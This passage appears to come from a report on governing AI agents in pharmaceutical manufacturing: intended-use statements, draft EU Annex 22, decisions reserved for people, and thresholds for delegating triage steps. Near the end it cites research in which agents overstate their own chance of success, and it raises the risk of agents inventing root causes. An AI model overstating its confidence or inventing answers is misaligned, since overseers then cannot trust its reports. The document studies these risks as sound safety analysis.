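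An intended-use statement needs to describe an agent's tools and outputs in more detail than it would for an ordinary model. If the statement requires the agent to return its search terms along with its results, an investigator can see, for example, that it searched for "overweight" but not "high weight". The agent also needs a way to report that a search did not finish, because otherwise a database outage could look the same as a search that found no records.

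An exclusion limits what the agent does, whereas foreseeable misuse is what people or other systems might do with it. The most likely misuse here is probably an investigator treating an empty list as proof that the problem is new.

The full statement might read:

| Part | Wording for the tablet plant |
|---|---|
| Task | Find and summarise closed deviations related to one open deviation, for the investigator assigned to it |
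| Inputs | The open record and all deviations closed in the past ten years, in English, including scanned handwritten forms |
| Known limitations | Missing or wrong equipment numbers; nicknames for machines; illegible scans |
| Sites and products | All tablet products made on the four presses at the main site, with test results reported for each press |
| Tools | Search and read the deviation database and the equipment list; no web access and no changes to any record |
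| Outputs | Record numbers, a summary of each record with links to the passages it relies on, and the search terms; or a notice that the search found nothing or did not finish |
| Exclusions | Does not classify the deviation, name a cause, decide whether a problem is recurring, or open, edit or close a record |
| Foreseeable misuse | Treating an empty list as proof of a new problem; asking the agent for the cause; using it for packaging; feeding its list to another agent that classifies deviations |
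| Investigator's responsibility | Read the records it cites, and search independently before concluding that a problem is new |

Neither the EU draft nor FDA's guidance prescribes this layout. The task, inputs, limitations, subgroups and human responsibility follow Annex 22, and the misuse row draws on the AI Act. The table also lists tools and exclusions because an agent could otherwise choose them itself.

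### Finding related deviations and determining root cause

A tool that finds related deviations and a tool that names the root cause could use the same model and records, but Drapeau stresses that the company would need very different evidence for each.

To test retrieval, the plant could take 100 closed cases and have investigators mark the related records in advance. It could then count how many of those records the agent finds and how many irrelevant ones it adds, and check whether the agent's summaries match the originals. Testers must hide anything written after each case opened, or the agent could follow references in the final report. They should also run each case several times, since the agent may take different steps each time.

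Draft Annex 22 would then have the plant set acceptance criteria for the agent at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces. If investigators searching by hand find 85% of the related records, the agent must find at least 85%. Drapeau observes that most organisations have never measured the error rate of the human process, so the plant may have to measure how well its investigators perform before it can test the agent.

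Root causes are harder to test because the right answer is often uncertain. The cause named in a closed investigation may be wrong, as FDA's criticism of K.C. Pharmaceuticals' investigations shows. If the test treats every old conclusion as correct, an agent could score perfectly by repeating old mistakes. It is better to test on cases where someone confirmed the cause independently, for instance by changing the feeder setting back and forth and seeing the tablet weight change with it. There will be fewer of these cases, and they may be easier than the rest.

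Some causes are not in the records. If the technician in the tablet plant had not written down the change to the feeder setting, no search could have found it, and the agent should have reported that the records do not establish a cause. The test set needs cases like this to check whether the agent stops or invents a plausible answer.

FDA's risk factors support the same conclusion. Both tools help explain why the tablets were overweight, and a wrong explanation has the same consequence whichever tool contributed to it. But the model's influence differs. An investigator who receives a list still has to inspect the press and talk to the technician, while one who receives a cause may only check that it sounds reasonable. The retrieval agent's influence is low only if investigators also search for themselves. If they stop, its influence rises, and the original test may no longer be enough.

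### Does a narrow statement waste a general agent?

One objection to narrow intended-use statements is that companies buy agents because they can do many things. Drapeau concedes that the value comes from delegation, and that little agency is left if a person still performs every retrieval, interpretation and decision. An agent with a broader scope might notice that the tablets became heavier just after the plant changed its lactose supplier, even though nobody had asked it to check. Narrow statements also cost money, because ten tasks could need ten sets of test cases, with some tests repeated whenever the model's supplier updates it.

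Drapeau replies that agents should be deployed quickly on narrow tasks where a failure does limited damage, and that more evidence should be required as their authority grows. This argument is stronger if the plant limits the task but not the method. Under the intended-use statement above, the agent may choose its own search terms, follow a lead from one record to another and try again when a search fails. The plant could also give it access to supplier records and add an output called "other observations for the investigator". The agent could then report the change of lactose without authority to name it as the cause.

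This answers the objection well for work that someone can check, such as finding records. It is less convincing for open-ended investigation, where the most useful finding may be one that nobody thought to test for. Drapeau gives no figures for what either approach saves or misses, so the loss from a narrow intended use is unknown. A plant could estimate it by logging the requests that the agent declines as out of scope. If investigators keep asking for the same excluded task, that task is a good candidate for the next intended-use statement, and the logged requests can serve as the first test cases.

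## Which decisions must stay with people?

A plant cannot give an agent a decision that the law assigns to somebody else, however broadly it writes the intended-use statement. The law assigns few decisions this way. Most other limits on agents come from regulators' drafts, industry standards or a company's own procedures, which are easier to change than the law.

| Decision | Who takes it | Where the limit comes from |
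|---|---|---|
| Certify a medicine batch for the EU market | A Qualified Person | EU law |
| Approve or reject a drug batch, procedure or specification in the US | The quality unit | US law, which does not expressly require a human |
| Clear an AI agent's output for GMP work | An authorised human in the quality unit | FDA's condition for one company |
| Release a medical device in the US | A person whose identity the manufacturer records | ISO 13485, part of US law since February 2026 |
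| Stop production of faulty car parts | Staff responsible for conformity, who must have this power | IATF 16949, which carmakers require by contract |
| Make a critical GMP decision | Not generative AI | Draft EU Annex 22 |
| Classify a deviation | Usually a quality assurance specialist | Company procedure |

### The quality unit under US law

eCFR's *§ 211.22 Responsibilities of quality control unit* assigns the approvals it lists to the quality unit, but never uses the word "human". The definition in 21 CFR 210.3 doesn't use it either, and describes the unit as "any person or organizational element" that the company designates for quality control duties. A company could try to argue that an organisational element may consist partly of software.

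Other rules make that argument weak. Under 21 CFR 211.186, one person must prepare and sign each master production record, and a second person must independently check and sign it. 21 CFR Part 11, which covers FDA's rules on electronic records, ties each electronic signature to a single individual. An agent could draft the master record for a new tablet strength, but one person would have to adopt the draft and another check it. If the agent signed with a specialist's login, the signature would violate Part 11 even if the record was good.

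Section 211.22 lets the quality unit choose how it reaches a decision. The unit can have software compare a batch's results with the specification, or it can read an agent's summary of an investigation, as long as the unit itself approves or rejects.

FDA's restart condition for Purolea went further by requiring an "authorized human representative" of the quality unit to clear an AI agent's output. It states explicitly that the reviewer must be human, which Part 211 only implies. Because the reviewer must also represent the quality unit, a production engineer's check would not be enough.

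FDA cited existing law in its warning letter, but such letters are advisory and do not bind other companies. Those companies should still treat human approval of batches, procedures and specifications as a legal requirement, because 211.22 already makes the quality unit responsible for them.

### The Qualified Person in the EU

EU Directive 2001/83/EC requires every medicines manufacturer to have at least one Qualified Person, who normally needs a university qualification in pharmacy, chemistry or a related subject, as well as practical experience. Under Article 51, this person must certify in a register that each batch meets the legal requirements. Member states may suspend a Qualified Person who is facing proceedings for neglecting these duties. Software cannot meet these conditions, so an AI agent cannot be entitled to certify a batch, however well it performs in tests.

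The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015) explains how certification works. The Qualified Person must personally ensure three things:

- The site's manufacturing authorisation permits the certification.
- The company has met any additional duties under national law.
- The register, or an equivalent document, records the certification.

The annex lists another 21 tasks that the Qualified Person may delegate to "appropriately trained personnel or third parties". They include checking that the batch records are complete, that test results meet the registered specification, and that any investigation has gone far enough to support certification. The Qualified Person remains responsible for all of them and needs continuing assurance that it is reasonable to rely on the quality system.

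More generally, Chapter 2 of the EU's GMP guide allows people in responsible positions, such as the heads of production and quality control, to delegate their duties to designated deputies with satisfactory qualifications. A Qualified Person may delegate responsibilities only to another Qualified Person. Under the two texts, many people may do the work behind a certificate, but only a small group may be responsible for it.

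An agent is not a trained member of staff, and "third parties" most naturally means other companies and the people who work for them. It is therefore safest to delegate the task to a person who uses the agent. For the overweight tablets, a specialist could be responsible for confirming that the investigation is complete while an agent lists any open actions. The Qualified Person would then need assurance about both the specialist and the agent. Neither text mentions AI, so this is an interpretation.

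The Qualified Person's discretion is also limited. Under Annex 16, they may certify a batch affected by an unexpected deviation only if the batch meets its registered specifications and a risk assessment shows that the effect on quality, safety and efficacy is negligible. If the overweight tablets fail the registered specification, the Qualified Person cannot use this provision to certify them, even if an agent recommends it.

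Annex 16 and Chapter 2 are guidance on how to apply the law, while the duty to certify is in the directive itself. Regulators could therefore revise the guidance to allow AI as one way of completing the 21 tasks, but letting an agent certify would take new legislation.

### Medical devices and car parts

ISO 13485, the international quality-system standard for medical devices, became part of US law on 2 February 2026, when FDA's revised Part 820 took effect. Management must document who has responsibility and authority, and give the people who verify work the independence to do so. The manufacturer may not release a product before completing the planned checks, and must record the identity of the person who authorised the release. It must also record the identity of the person who authorised any concession, which is permission to use a product that does not meet its requirements.

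The standard assumes that a person authorises release, but does not specify what that person must examine. Suppose a named manager at a company that makes glucose meters approves a rule that software will ship every lot that passes all its tests. The company could argue that the manager has authorised each release in advance. The standard's wording does not clearly rule this out, but the company would have to show an inspector which person authorised a given lot and that the software followed the rule.

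The EU's Medical Device Regulation creates the role of person responsible for regulatory compliance. This person must ensure that the company properly checks its devices before release but, unlike a Qualified Person, does not have to certify each batch.

IATF 16949, the car industry's quality standard, is not law, but carmakers commonly require their suppliers to hold certification. Under the standard, the staff responsible for product conformity must have the authority to stop shipment and production to correct a quality problem, and every shift must include someone in charge of conformity. If a process cannot stop immediately, the supplier must contain the affected batch and keep it from the customer.

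These provisions guarantee that certain people can stop the line, but they allow a machine to stop it too. An agent that halts a press when it detects cracked parts would be compatible with the standard. If the agent could also restart the press over an inspector's objection, the inspector would no longer have the authority that the standard requires. The supplier needs the customer's permission before shipping parts that differ from what the customer approved, so neither the supplier nor an agent can make that decision alone.

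### The scope of draft Annex 22

Draft Annex 22 restricts the types of AI model that manufacturers can use, but it does not list decisions that must stay with people. According to the text published by PIC/S, it covers models that learned from data and that manufacturers use in critical GMP applications, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. These models should be static (their parameters are fixed, so they do not learn during use) and deterministic (they always give the same output for the same input).

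A camera system with both properties could accept or reject tablets without a person looking at each one, once it had passed the tests in the draft. The annex would let some machines make critical decisions but limit generative AI, including large language models, to non-critical work.

The draft excludes language models by name and presents this as a consequence of requiring determinism, but some language models might meet that requirement. A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, but its operator can often turn the randomness off. A frozen model on tightly controlled hardware might then give the same answer every time.

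A deterministic model can still be wrong. A classifier that underrates a packaging deviation today will underrate an identical report tomorrow. Determinism does make test results easier to interpret, because a case the model handled correctly in testing will have the same result in use.

### How agents fall under the draft

The draft's definition of AI includes systems with "varying levels of autonomy", so it covers agents without naming them. Besides counting language-model agents as generative, Drapeau treats an agent that learns during use as dynamic, and one that may take different routes through the same task as probabilistic. In the tablet plant, this would have the following results:

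| Agent | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| A language-model agent that decides whether to reject a batch | Excluded, because the task is critical |
| A language-model agent that prepares a training timetable | Probably allowed as non-critical, with a qualified person responsible for the output |
| A fixed program that runs a frozen defect classifier and diverts bad tablets | Allowed in critical work if it passes the tests |
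| A press controller that keeps learning from each batch | Excluded from critical work as a dynamic model |
| A language model that chooses when to run the frozen classifier | Not addressed directly |

The last case could become common. Under the draft, a model may consist of several models, each automating one process step, but the draft has no rule for a mix of permitted and excluded models. If the language model can skip the classifier, it can affect the tablets as much as the classifier does. A cautious reading would then apply the exclusion to the whole agent.

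Memory is another difficulty. If an agent saves notes on every investigation and consults them in later ones, its behaviour changes with experience even though its parameters stay fixed, which fits one part of the draft's definition of a static model. A plant could avoid this by clearing the notes after each case, but the agent might then be less useful.

The draft relies heavily on the word "critical" but does not explain what makes an impact "direct". The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2025) warned in its consultation response that companies might therefore interpret "critical" too cautiously and delay useful AI.

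Batch disposition is clearly critical. Closing a deviation probably is too, because it changes an official record and ends the inquiry. Classifying a deviation is harder to place. A specialist may approve the agent's proposal, but if a deviation is wrongly classified as minor, nobody may look for its cause. Human approval alone probably does not make a use non-critical, since the draft also has provisions for models that only advise a human decision-maker. Searching closed deviations is the most likely to be non-critical, as long as investigators also do their own searches.

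### From the 2025 consultation to a final text

An inspectors' working group at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote the draft with PIC/S. Drapeau adds that FDA and the UK regulator took part as observers, and that manufacturers exporting to the EU must meet EU GMP rules wherever they operate. According to Pharmaceutical Online, the consultation ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025, alongside revisions of the documentation chapter and Annex 11, which covers computerised systems.

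EMA had received about 1,300 comments when it met with industry on 4 February (EMA, 2026). Trade associations asked for a more flexible approach that could allow language models in critical work. The regulators replied that they had no current position on the points raised.

By May, the inspectors were considering whether the text could focus on a model's effect on patients and products, and on how to reduce the risks, instead of on whether the model is deterministic. The group's chair, Brendan Cuddy, described the drafting group's choice in Cell & Gene's *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026). EMA held an expert workshop on 30 June, and the drafting group planned to review the contributions in a closed session the next day.

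In November, Pharmaceutical Online gave a publication date of the end of 2026, which came from EMA's February meeting. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting on 16 June, already give early 2027. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets a target of the last quarter of 2026 for sending a final text to the European Commission. This is compatible with publication in early 2027 if publication follows a few weeks or months after the text is sent.

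EMA also expected the workshop to produce a report, which Drapeau still described as forthcoming in mid-August.

The exclusion of generative AI is a draft position until a final text appears. A manufacturer that used a language model for critical work today would not be breaking Annex 22, but it would still have to satisfy the existing GMP rules, including Annex 11, and it should expect an inspector to have read the draft.

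### Why the inspectors might exclude generative AI

The draft gives no reasons for the exclusion, but EMA's questions for the workshop indicate what concerned its inspectors. Several were about guardrails, controls around a model that block, correct or flag bad outputs. EMA asked how reliably guardrails can prevent, detect or contain invented data and incorrect recommendations, and what should happen when they fail. It also asked how guardrails can stay effective as the model changes, and what risks arise when they run on systems outside the manufacturer's control.

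Drapeau offers a more technical explanation, although the inspectors have not adopted it as theirs. He identifies four of the draft's requirements that are hard to apply to large language models:

- Test data must be independent of training data. A plant that buys a model trained on a huge collection of text cannot inspect that collection, so it may not know whether the model has already seen the test cases.
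- The system should record which features of the input led to a decision. A language model can write a plausible explanation, but the explanation is more output from the same model and may not describe how it reached the answer.
- The model should have a confidence threshold, and the draft suggests marking very uncertain cases "undecided". A language model's word probabilities do not measure whether a statement is true, so it can be confidently wrong.
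- The manufacturer must control changes to the model. A supplier that hosts the model may change it without the manufacturer being able to tell.

The problems with test data and supplier changes have partial solutions. The draft allows a manufacturer to collect test data after training, so the tablet plant could test a fixed version of the model on deviations that occurred later. The plant could also run a downloaded model on its own servers, or buy a version that the supplier has agreed by contract not to change.

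An agent's explanations and reported confidence are hard to verify. The plant can check the records an agent cites, but it can't learn from them why the agent ignored others. It can measure how often the agent is right when it reports high confidence, but only on questions with known answers. These difficulties justify more caution with open-ended judgements, such as naming a root cause, than with tasks whose results someone can check independently.

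### Industry's case for a risk-based route

ISPE asked regulators to allow generative and continuously learning models in critical work if the manufacturer has rigorously evaluated them and justified their use based on risk. GMP Publishing says opposition to a blanket ban on technologies such as language models was a main theme of the consultation.

ISPE argues in part that risk comes in degrees, while the draft sorts every use into critical or non-critical. ISPE cites an international guideline, ICH Q9(R1), but the sentence it quotes is about how formal risk management should be and does not directly address how many classes of AI use to have. Its stronger example is a companion document to the ICH guidelines, which already divides manufacturing models into three levels by their impact on product quality. In such a scheme, a model that is one of several checks on tablet weight would need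 less evidence than a model whose prediction replaces the final test.

ISPE also proposes different measures for generative models, including the Brier score, which tests whether stated probabilities match what happens. For one case, it is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so a lower score is better. If an agent gives a 90% probability that a deviation is minor and it turns out to be major, the score is 0.9² = 0.81. If the agent had said 60%, the score would be 0.36. The measure penalises false confidence, but it needs cases with known answers. ISPE also proposes measuring coherence, or logical consistency, but an investigation report can be consistent and still name the wrong cause.

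The submission includes no results showing that models meeting these measures are safe enough for critical work. This may be partly because the consultation form limited each rationale to 600 characters. ISPE also argues that the exclusion would hold back innovation. That is a reason to look for an alternative, but it isn't evidence that an alternative would protect patients.

Drapeau makes a better case against requiring determinism. Drug companies already rely on cell-based tests, whose results vary, and on people, who vary even more. Under GMP, companies manage this variation by defining duties, setting acceptance criteria, training staff and monitoring performance. On this view, a manufacturer should be able to use a model whose outputs vary if it can show the variation stays within acceptable limits.

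The comparison with people has limits. Ten specialists who classify deviations will usually make somewhat different mistakes, and they may notice each other's. If ten sites use the same model, one weakness can affect all of them at once. This is a reason to monitor shared models closely, but it applies equally to the deterministic models that the draft allows. The industry side is right that determinism alone is a poor test of risk, but it has not yet shown what evidence should replace it.

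### Could some decisions be beyond any guardrail?

EMA asked the experts whether there are classes of critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough. It also asked whether guardrails might sometimes require so much effort that manufacturers should not use generative AI for the task.

EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists a speaker from EFPIA, the European drug industry's federation, to lead the session on these limits. EMA also invited academics and regulators, but the lead speakers on all six topics, who present the answers, come from industry bodies whose members would benefit from a looser rule.

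EMA also asks specifically about areas where a defect is hard to detect but could seriously affect a patient, which suggests where a limit might lie. The release of sterile injections is an example. Suppose one vial in every thousand is contaminated and a laboratory tests 20 vials. Even if the test never misses a contaminated vial, the laboratory has only about a 2% chance (1 − 0.999²⁰) of finding one.

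The decision to release a batch of vials depends heavily on judging how the company made it. For instance, an operator may have reached over open vials to clear a jam, and someone has to decide whether microbes could have got in. If an agent wrongly dismissed the event, the final test would rarely expose the mistake. Overweight tablets are an easier case because staff can weigh several hundred more before deciding.

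People also make mistakes about sterile batches, and the final test rarely exposes those either. The difficulty of detecting errors therefore does not prove that a person would decide better, but it does mean that a company cannot use a record of passed batches to show that an agent is safe. The company would need other evidence, such as past contamination events with confirmed causes, and there may be too few of these to test an agent properly. If so, it is reasonable to keep the decision with someone who can inspect the filling room, question the operator and reject the batch on suspicion alone.

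If EMA instead concludes that guardrails can be enough, the final annex could let agents do much more of the work before release. A Qualified Person would still have to certify each batch, because that duty comes from the directive.

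## How should an organisation decide which steps to delegate?

Laws and guidance reserve a few decisions for people, and a plant must decide which of the remaining steps an agent may take. It can split the workflow into steps, label each with the kind of authority it needs, and then judge how much harm an error in each step would do and how well the agent has performed that step in tests.

Suppose the tablet plant receives 1,000 deviation reports a year and wants an agent to triage them, which means sorting new reports so that each reaches the right person quickly. *Accelerating Decision Velocity* (Langer and Vuolo, 2026) identifies triage as a major bottleneck in drug manufacturing, largely because staff must first gather background such as the batch history and the state of the equipment. An agent could do much of this gathering.

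### Splitting the work into steps

"Triage the deviation" is too broad to delegate because it covers actions with very different consequences. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) describes an action by its operation, object, content, actor, tool and time. One of its examples is "notify the customer", which could mean drafting a message, sending it, logging it or asking for approval.

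In the tablet plant, "flag a repeat problem" is just as vague. It could mean mentioning earlier cases in a summary, adding a "possible repeat" tag that puts the record in a specialist's queue, or opening a corrective and preventive action (CAPA). The agent might write the same words each time, but only opening a CAPA starts a formal process with an owner and due dates. The plant should therefore list the three actions separately when deciding what to delegate.

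A list made in advance will still miss some steps. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent wrote the recipes for a coating machine. The instructions fixed the pressure and gas flows, while the agent chose the layer order and whether to abort or retry after a fault. People still had to step in, for instance to abort a run that had failed to start properly and to release a valve by hand. A plant needs a default for events like these, and the safest is for the agent to stop and ask.

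### Six decision rights

Drapeau sorts an agent's work into six decision rights, which fit the triage agent as follows:

| Decision right | What the agent does | Example in triage |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Retrieves or monitors information | Pull closed deviations for the same press |
| Interpret | Gives the information a meaning | Conclude that three of them look like the same fault |
| Recommend | Proposes an action | Suggest the class "major" |
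| Decide | Selects an outcome | Choose the "possible repeat" tag |
| Execute | Changes the state of the workflow | Write the tag to the record, or open a CAPA |
| Approve | Makes a decision that someone must answer for under GMP | Close the deviation |

A plant can tell whether an agent is recommending or deciding by checking what happens if nobody responds. An agent that proposes "minor" is recommending if the record stays unclassified until a specialist chooses a class, but deciding if "minor" takes effect after two days without an objection.

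The labels resemble an older model from research on how people work with machines. In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank ranked the automation of remotely controlled undersea vehicles on a ten-level scale, from a person doing everything to a computer acting on its own. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens added that one system can have a different level of automation for each of four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. For example, a control room might collect all its sensor readings automatically while an operator controls every valve.

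Drapeau's steps closely match those in this model, though Drapeau does not cite it. Observing corresponds to acquiring information, interpreting to analysing it, and executing to carrying out a decision. Drapeau splits selecting a decision into recommending and deciding. Approving has no counterpart, because the older model covers operating a system but not accountability for a batch of medicine.

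Parasuraman and colleagues also stress that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. A specialist who no longer searches old records may become worse at recognising a repeat problem, which matters if they are also supposed to catch the agent's mistakes.

Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators of complex plants, are sceptical about how much such models can predict. In a reply to a fellow researcher, they agree that the models' predictions show a "frustrating discrepancy" with what people do in practice. The six labels are still a good way to record who does what, but a plant should not assume that specialists will examine an agent's work more carefully just because the procedure calls it a recommendation.

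### Severity, reversibility, detectability and evidence

An organisation needs more than a step's label to decide whether to delegate it. Writing a tag and opening a CAPA are both "execute" steps, but a mistaken CAPA causes far more trouble. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a general framework for handing tasks to AI, lists criticality, reversibility and verifiability among the task characteristics that matter for delegation. A plant can consider similar characteristics for each step, along with the agent's record.

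Severity is the worst result that an error could plausibly cause. A wrong "possible repeat" tag might waste 20 minutes of a specialist's time, whereas wrongly closing a deviation could leave faulty tablets on the market.

A step is reversible only if its consequences can be undone as well as its record. Staff can reopen a closed deviation in seconds, but by then the affected tablets may have reached patients.

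Detectability is whether someone would notice an error in time, and it can differ between two errors in the same step. A specialist who opens a wrongly tagged record will see the mistake, but nobody has a reason to open a record the agent failed to tag. The plant could have specialists check 50 untagged records a month to find such omissions.

The evidence must concern the step itself, not a neighbouring one such as retrieval.

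| Step | If the agent is wrong | Can staff undo it? | Would anyone notice? | Agent's authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search closed records | A repeat problem stays hidden | Yes, by searching again | Often not | Acts alone, with regular checks by hand |
| Propose a class | A specialist may accept the wrong class | Yes, until the class takes effect | Sometimes | Recommends only |
| Add a "possible repeat" tag | A specialist wastes 20 minutes | Yes, in seconds | Yes, if the tag is wrong; often not if it is missing | Acts alone if confident enough |
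| Open a CAPA | A formal process starts without cause | Yes, with a written reason | Yes, the CAPA owner would | Asks first unless very confident |
| Close a deviation | Faulty tablets may stay on sale | Not if patients have taken them | Often not | Never |

Langer and Vuolo propose a similar table, which they call an action authorization matrix. It lists the authority level each action requires, such as operator or quality assurance, and the action's impact under GMP rules. They would also define what each agent may and may not do, when it must escalate and who must approve. Their article gives no results from a plant that has used the matrix.

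The plant should not average the answers in each row, because an average can hide a severe risk. Quality engineers often rate a possible failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the ratings. A catastrophic but rare failure (10 × 1 × 5) then scores the same as a moderate and fairly common one (5 × 5 × 2). Similarly, an agent that closed all 1,000 deviations in a year with 99% accuracy would get about ten wrong, and some of those errors could be irreversible.

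### Capability levels and autonomy levels

ExxonMobil's framework rates a whole system rather than its separate steps, and the system's capability limits how much autonomy it is allowed. Zheng and colleagues rate capability from C1 to C5 and allowed autonomy from A1 to A5, and a C3 agent can have at most A3.

| Level | Capability (C) | Allowed autonomy (A) | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Returns a result when called, such as recognising a pattern | Performs one local task when a person calls it | "Hands on" |
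| 2 | Reasons well enough to help people decide | Gives advice, and people take every action | "Instructions on" |
| 3 | Plans and uses tools to complete a task that people have defined | Carries out a workflow under supervision | "Eyes on" |
| 4 | Plans open-ended work from a goal | Pursues a goal within fixed limits, without approval for each action | "Mind on" |
| 5 | Runs and adapts an entire operation | Makes decisions under policies that people set beforehand | "Mind off" |

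If the risk is too high even at A1, the company should redesign the application before deploying it. At A3, each action must have human approval, be reversible, or come with a way to limit the damage. Zheng and colleagues count a coding agent's changes to a source-control repository as reversible, but not an agent's commands to a chemical process. They expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3.

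The scale draws on *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Zheng and colleagues object that these levels come with no method for assessing what an agent can do or what could go wrong.

ExxonMobil has applied its framework to two deployed systems, one of which finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can plan and carry out a repair from a request such as "find and fix data gaps", which makes it C4, but the company runs it at A3. A badly chosen repair job could corrupt other data, so a person approves consequential actions. The company lets the system act because staff can check the results against the original data and reverse the repairs.

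The other system helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It is C3, but the company allows it only to advise, at A2. Engineers have no independent reference for checking many of its answers, and they can't undo a bad choice of equipment once it is installed in a well. In both cases, reversibility and detectability changed a real decision. But ExxonMobil's own staff wrote the account and gave no error rates, so it can't show whether the company chose the right levels.

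A single level would be too coarse for the triage agent, because the plant might accept A3 for tagging and A2 for classification but not let the agent close records at any level. The levels are more useful for setting a ceiling on the whole system. Zheng and colleagues advise rating the combined system because several C3 agents working together can amount to C4.

An agent's level can also change over time. *HERA* (2026) describes an agent for measuring quantum devices that runs in two modes. In one, the agent writes each measurement and a human operator executes it. In the other, which the operator authorises with an agreed phrase, the agent executes the measurements itself. A plant could start the triage agent the same way, with specialists applying the tags it proposes, and let the agent apply them itself once its results justify the change.

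### A threshold that rises with severity

Armesto and Kolb express the authority boundary as a formula. An agent may take an action *a* without asking if

Pr[σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a) | h, K] ≥ α(R(a))

The probability that an action meets all four conditions must be at least as high as a threshold, which rises or stays level as the action becomes more severe. The set of actions that pass is called the delegation envelope.

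| Symbol | Meaning | Example for the triage agent |
|---|---|---|
| a | An action available to the agent | Add a "possible repeat" tag to deviation 114 |
| σ(a) | The action fits the task | The same problem has occurred before |
| ε(a) | The action rests on acceptable evidence | The earlier cases come from the official database, and the search finished |
| π(a) | The agent used a permitted method | It compared the records as the procedure requires |
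| ι(a) | The agent has authority for the action | The plant allows this agent to add this tag |
| ∧ | "And": all the conditions must hold | A correct tag based on an unfinished search fails |
| K | The written rules that define the four conditions | The plant's rules for triage |
| h | The history of the case so far | The records the agent has read and the steps it has taken |
| Pr[…] | The probability that all four conditions hold, given h and K | 0.95 |
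| R(a) | The severity of the action | Low for a tag, higher for a CAPA |
| α | The rule that turns severity into a required probability | 0.90 for a tag, 0.97 for a CAPA |

Armesto and Kolb also give most of these symbols a time index, since the rules and evidence can change during a case.

Suppose the probability is 0.95 for both adding the tag and opening a CAPA. The agent may add the tag, because the threshold for that is 0.90, but it must ask a specialist before opening the CAPA, where the threshold is 0.97. It may not close the deviation, whatever the probability.

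To enforce the ban on closing records, the plant should have ordinary software look up whether the agent has authority to close them. The agent does not, so ι(a) is false and the probability that all four conditions hold is zero. The plant should not rely on a very high threshold, because an overconfident agent could report 0.999 and pass. If the agent had to infer its own authority from a written procedure, it could misread the procedure and close the record anyway.

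The 0.95 also has to apply to all four conditions together. If the agent were 95% sure of each one and the conditions were independent, the combined probability would be 0.95⁴, or about 0.81, which is too low even for the tag.

Armesto and Kolb do not explain how to choose the thresholds. For low-stakes steps, a plant could compare the cost of asking, c, with the loss from a wrong action, L. If p is the probability that the action is right, acting alone has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L. The agent should act alone only if this loss is no more than c, which means p must be at least 1 − c/L.

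If a question about a tag takes two minutes and a wrong tag wastes 20, the confidence threshold for acting without asking is 1 − 2/20 = 0.90. If a question about a CAPA takes ten minutes and an unnecessary CAPA wastes about five and a half hours, the threshold is about 0.97. The calculation assumes that the specialist always answers correctly and that time is the only loss. It would be a poor way to decide about closing deviations, because it leaves out possible harm to patients.

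An organisation also has to check actions in combination, not just one at a time. Armesto and Kolb give the example of an institution that lets a person draft or approve a payment, but not do both for the same payment. The tablet plant could accidentally give an agent more authority than it intended. If its workflow software automatically closes every record tagged "duplicate", an agent with permission to add that tag can close deviations. The plant therefore has to consider what other software will do in response to each action.

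The formula makes a plant's assumptions explicit, but nobody has shown that it works in practice. Armesto and Kolb present a conceptual framework and report no experiment. Both are executives at a software company and mention two of its products as illustrations.

### Where the probability would come from

The formula's result is only as accurate as the probability put into it. The easiest source is the agent's own estimate, but this can be badly wrong. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to predict their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted a 77% chance but succeeded only 22% of the time.

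If the triage agent were similarly overconfident, its reported 0.95 would pass the 0.90 threshold even though many of its tags were wrong. Raising the threshold might only select the cases in which it was most overconfident. Asking the agent to review its finished work is not a dependable remedy either. In the experiments, agents tended to distinguish successes from failures better before they started than in a standard review afterwards, although the difference was not always statistically significant. Asking them to look for bugs gave the closest match between predicted and actual success (the best calibration).

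People are often overconfident too, but Dykstra (2026) argues in *Accountable partial understanding* that their colleagues have more ways to notice it. A person may hedge, admit ignorance or hand over a case in ways that others have learned to interpret. AI systems write almost equally fluently whether or not they have good grounds, so a specialist reading the triage agent's summaries may get little warning of the weak ones.

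Training can improve an agent's estimates of whether it will succeed. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports a method in which an agent attempts the same task several times and learns, at each step, to predict whether the whole attempt will succeed. In several environments, the training made a weak agent's confidence a reliable early signal of success or failure. This is good evidence that agents need not be overconfident. But the method requires records of which attempts succeeded, and staff at a plant may not learn for months whether a deviation was a repeat, if they ever do.

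A plant can also estimate the probability from the agent's track record. It could collect cases in which the agent reported a probability of about 0.95, have specialists judge them without seeing the agent's answer, and count how often the agent was right. To show with 95% statistical confidence that the agent is right at least 90% of the time, the plant needs 29 cases in a row without an error. It needs 99 for 97%, and 2,995 for 99.9%, which is about three years of reports. The cases must also resemble future ones, and the agent must stay the same throughout.

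The plant can use ordinary software, rather than the agent, to check whether the agent has authority to add a tag, whether the records came from the official database and whether the search finished. The agent's probability estimate then mainly concerns whether the new deviation repeats an old one. Specialists can score the agent's answers to that question, which they could not do for a general statement that the agent is 95% confident.

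### How small error rates add up

An agent that is reliable at every step can still make mistakes in many cases. Suppose the triage agent reads the report, finds related records, compares them, chooses a tag and writes a summary. If each step is right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, the agent gets all five steps right in about 90% of cases (0.98⁵). It would make at least one error on about 96 of the plant's 1,000 reports a year. To handle 98% of reports without error, it would need to be right about 99.6% of the time at each step.

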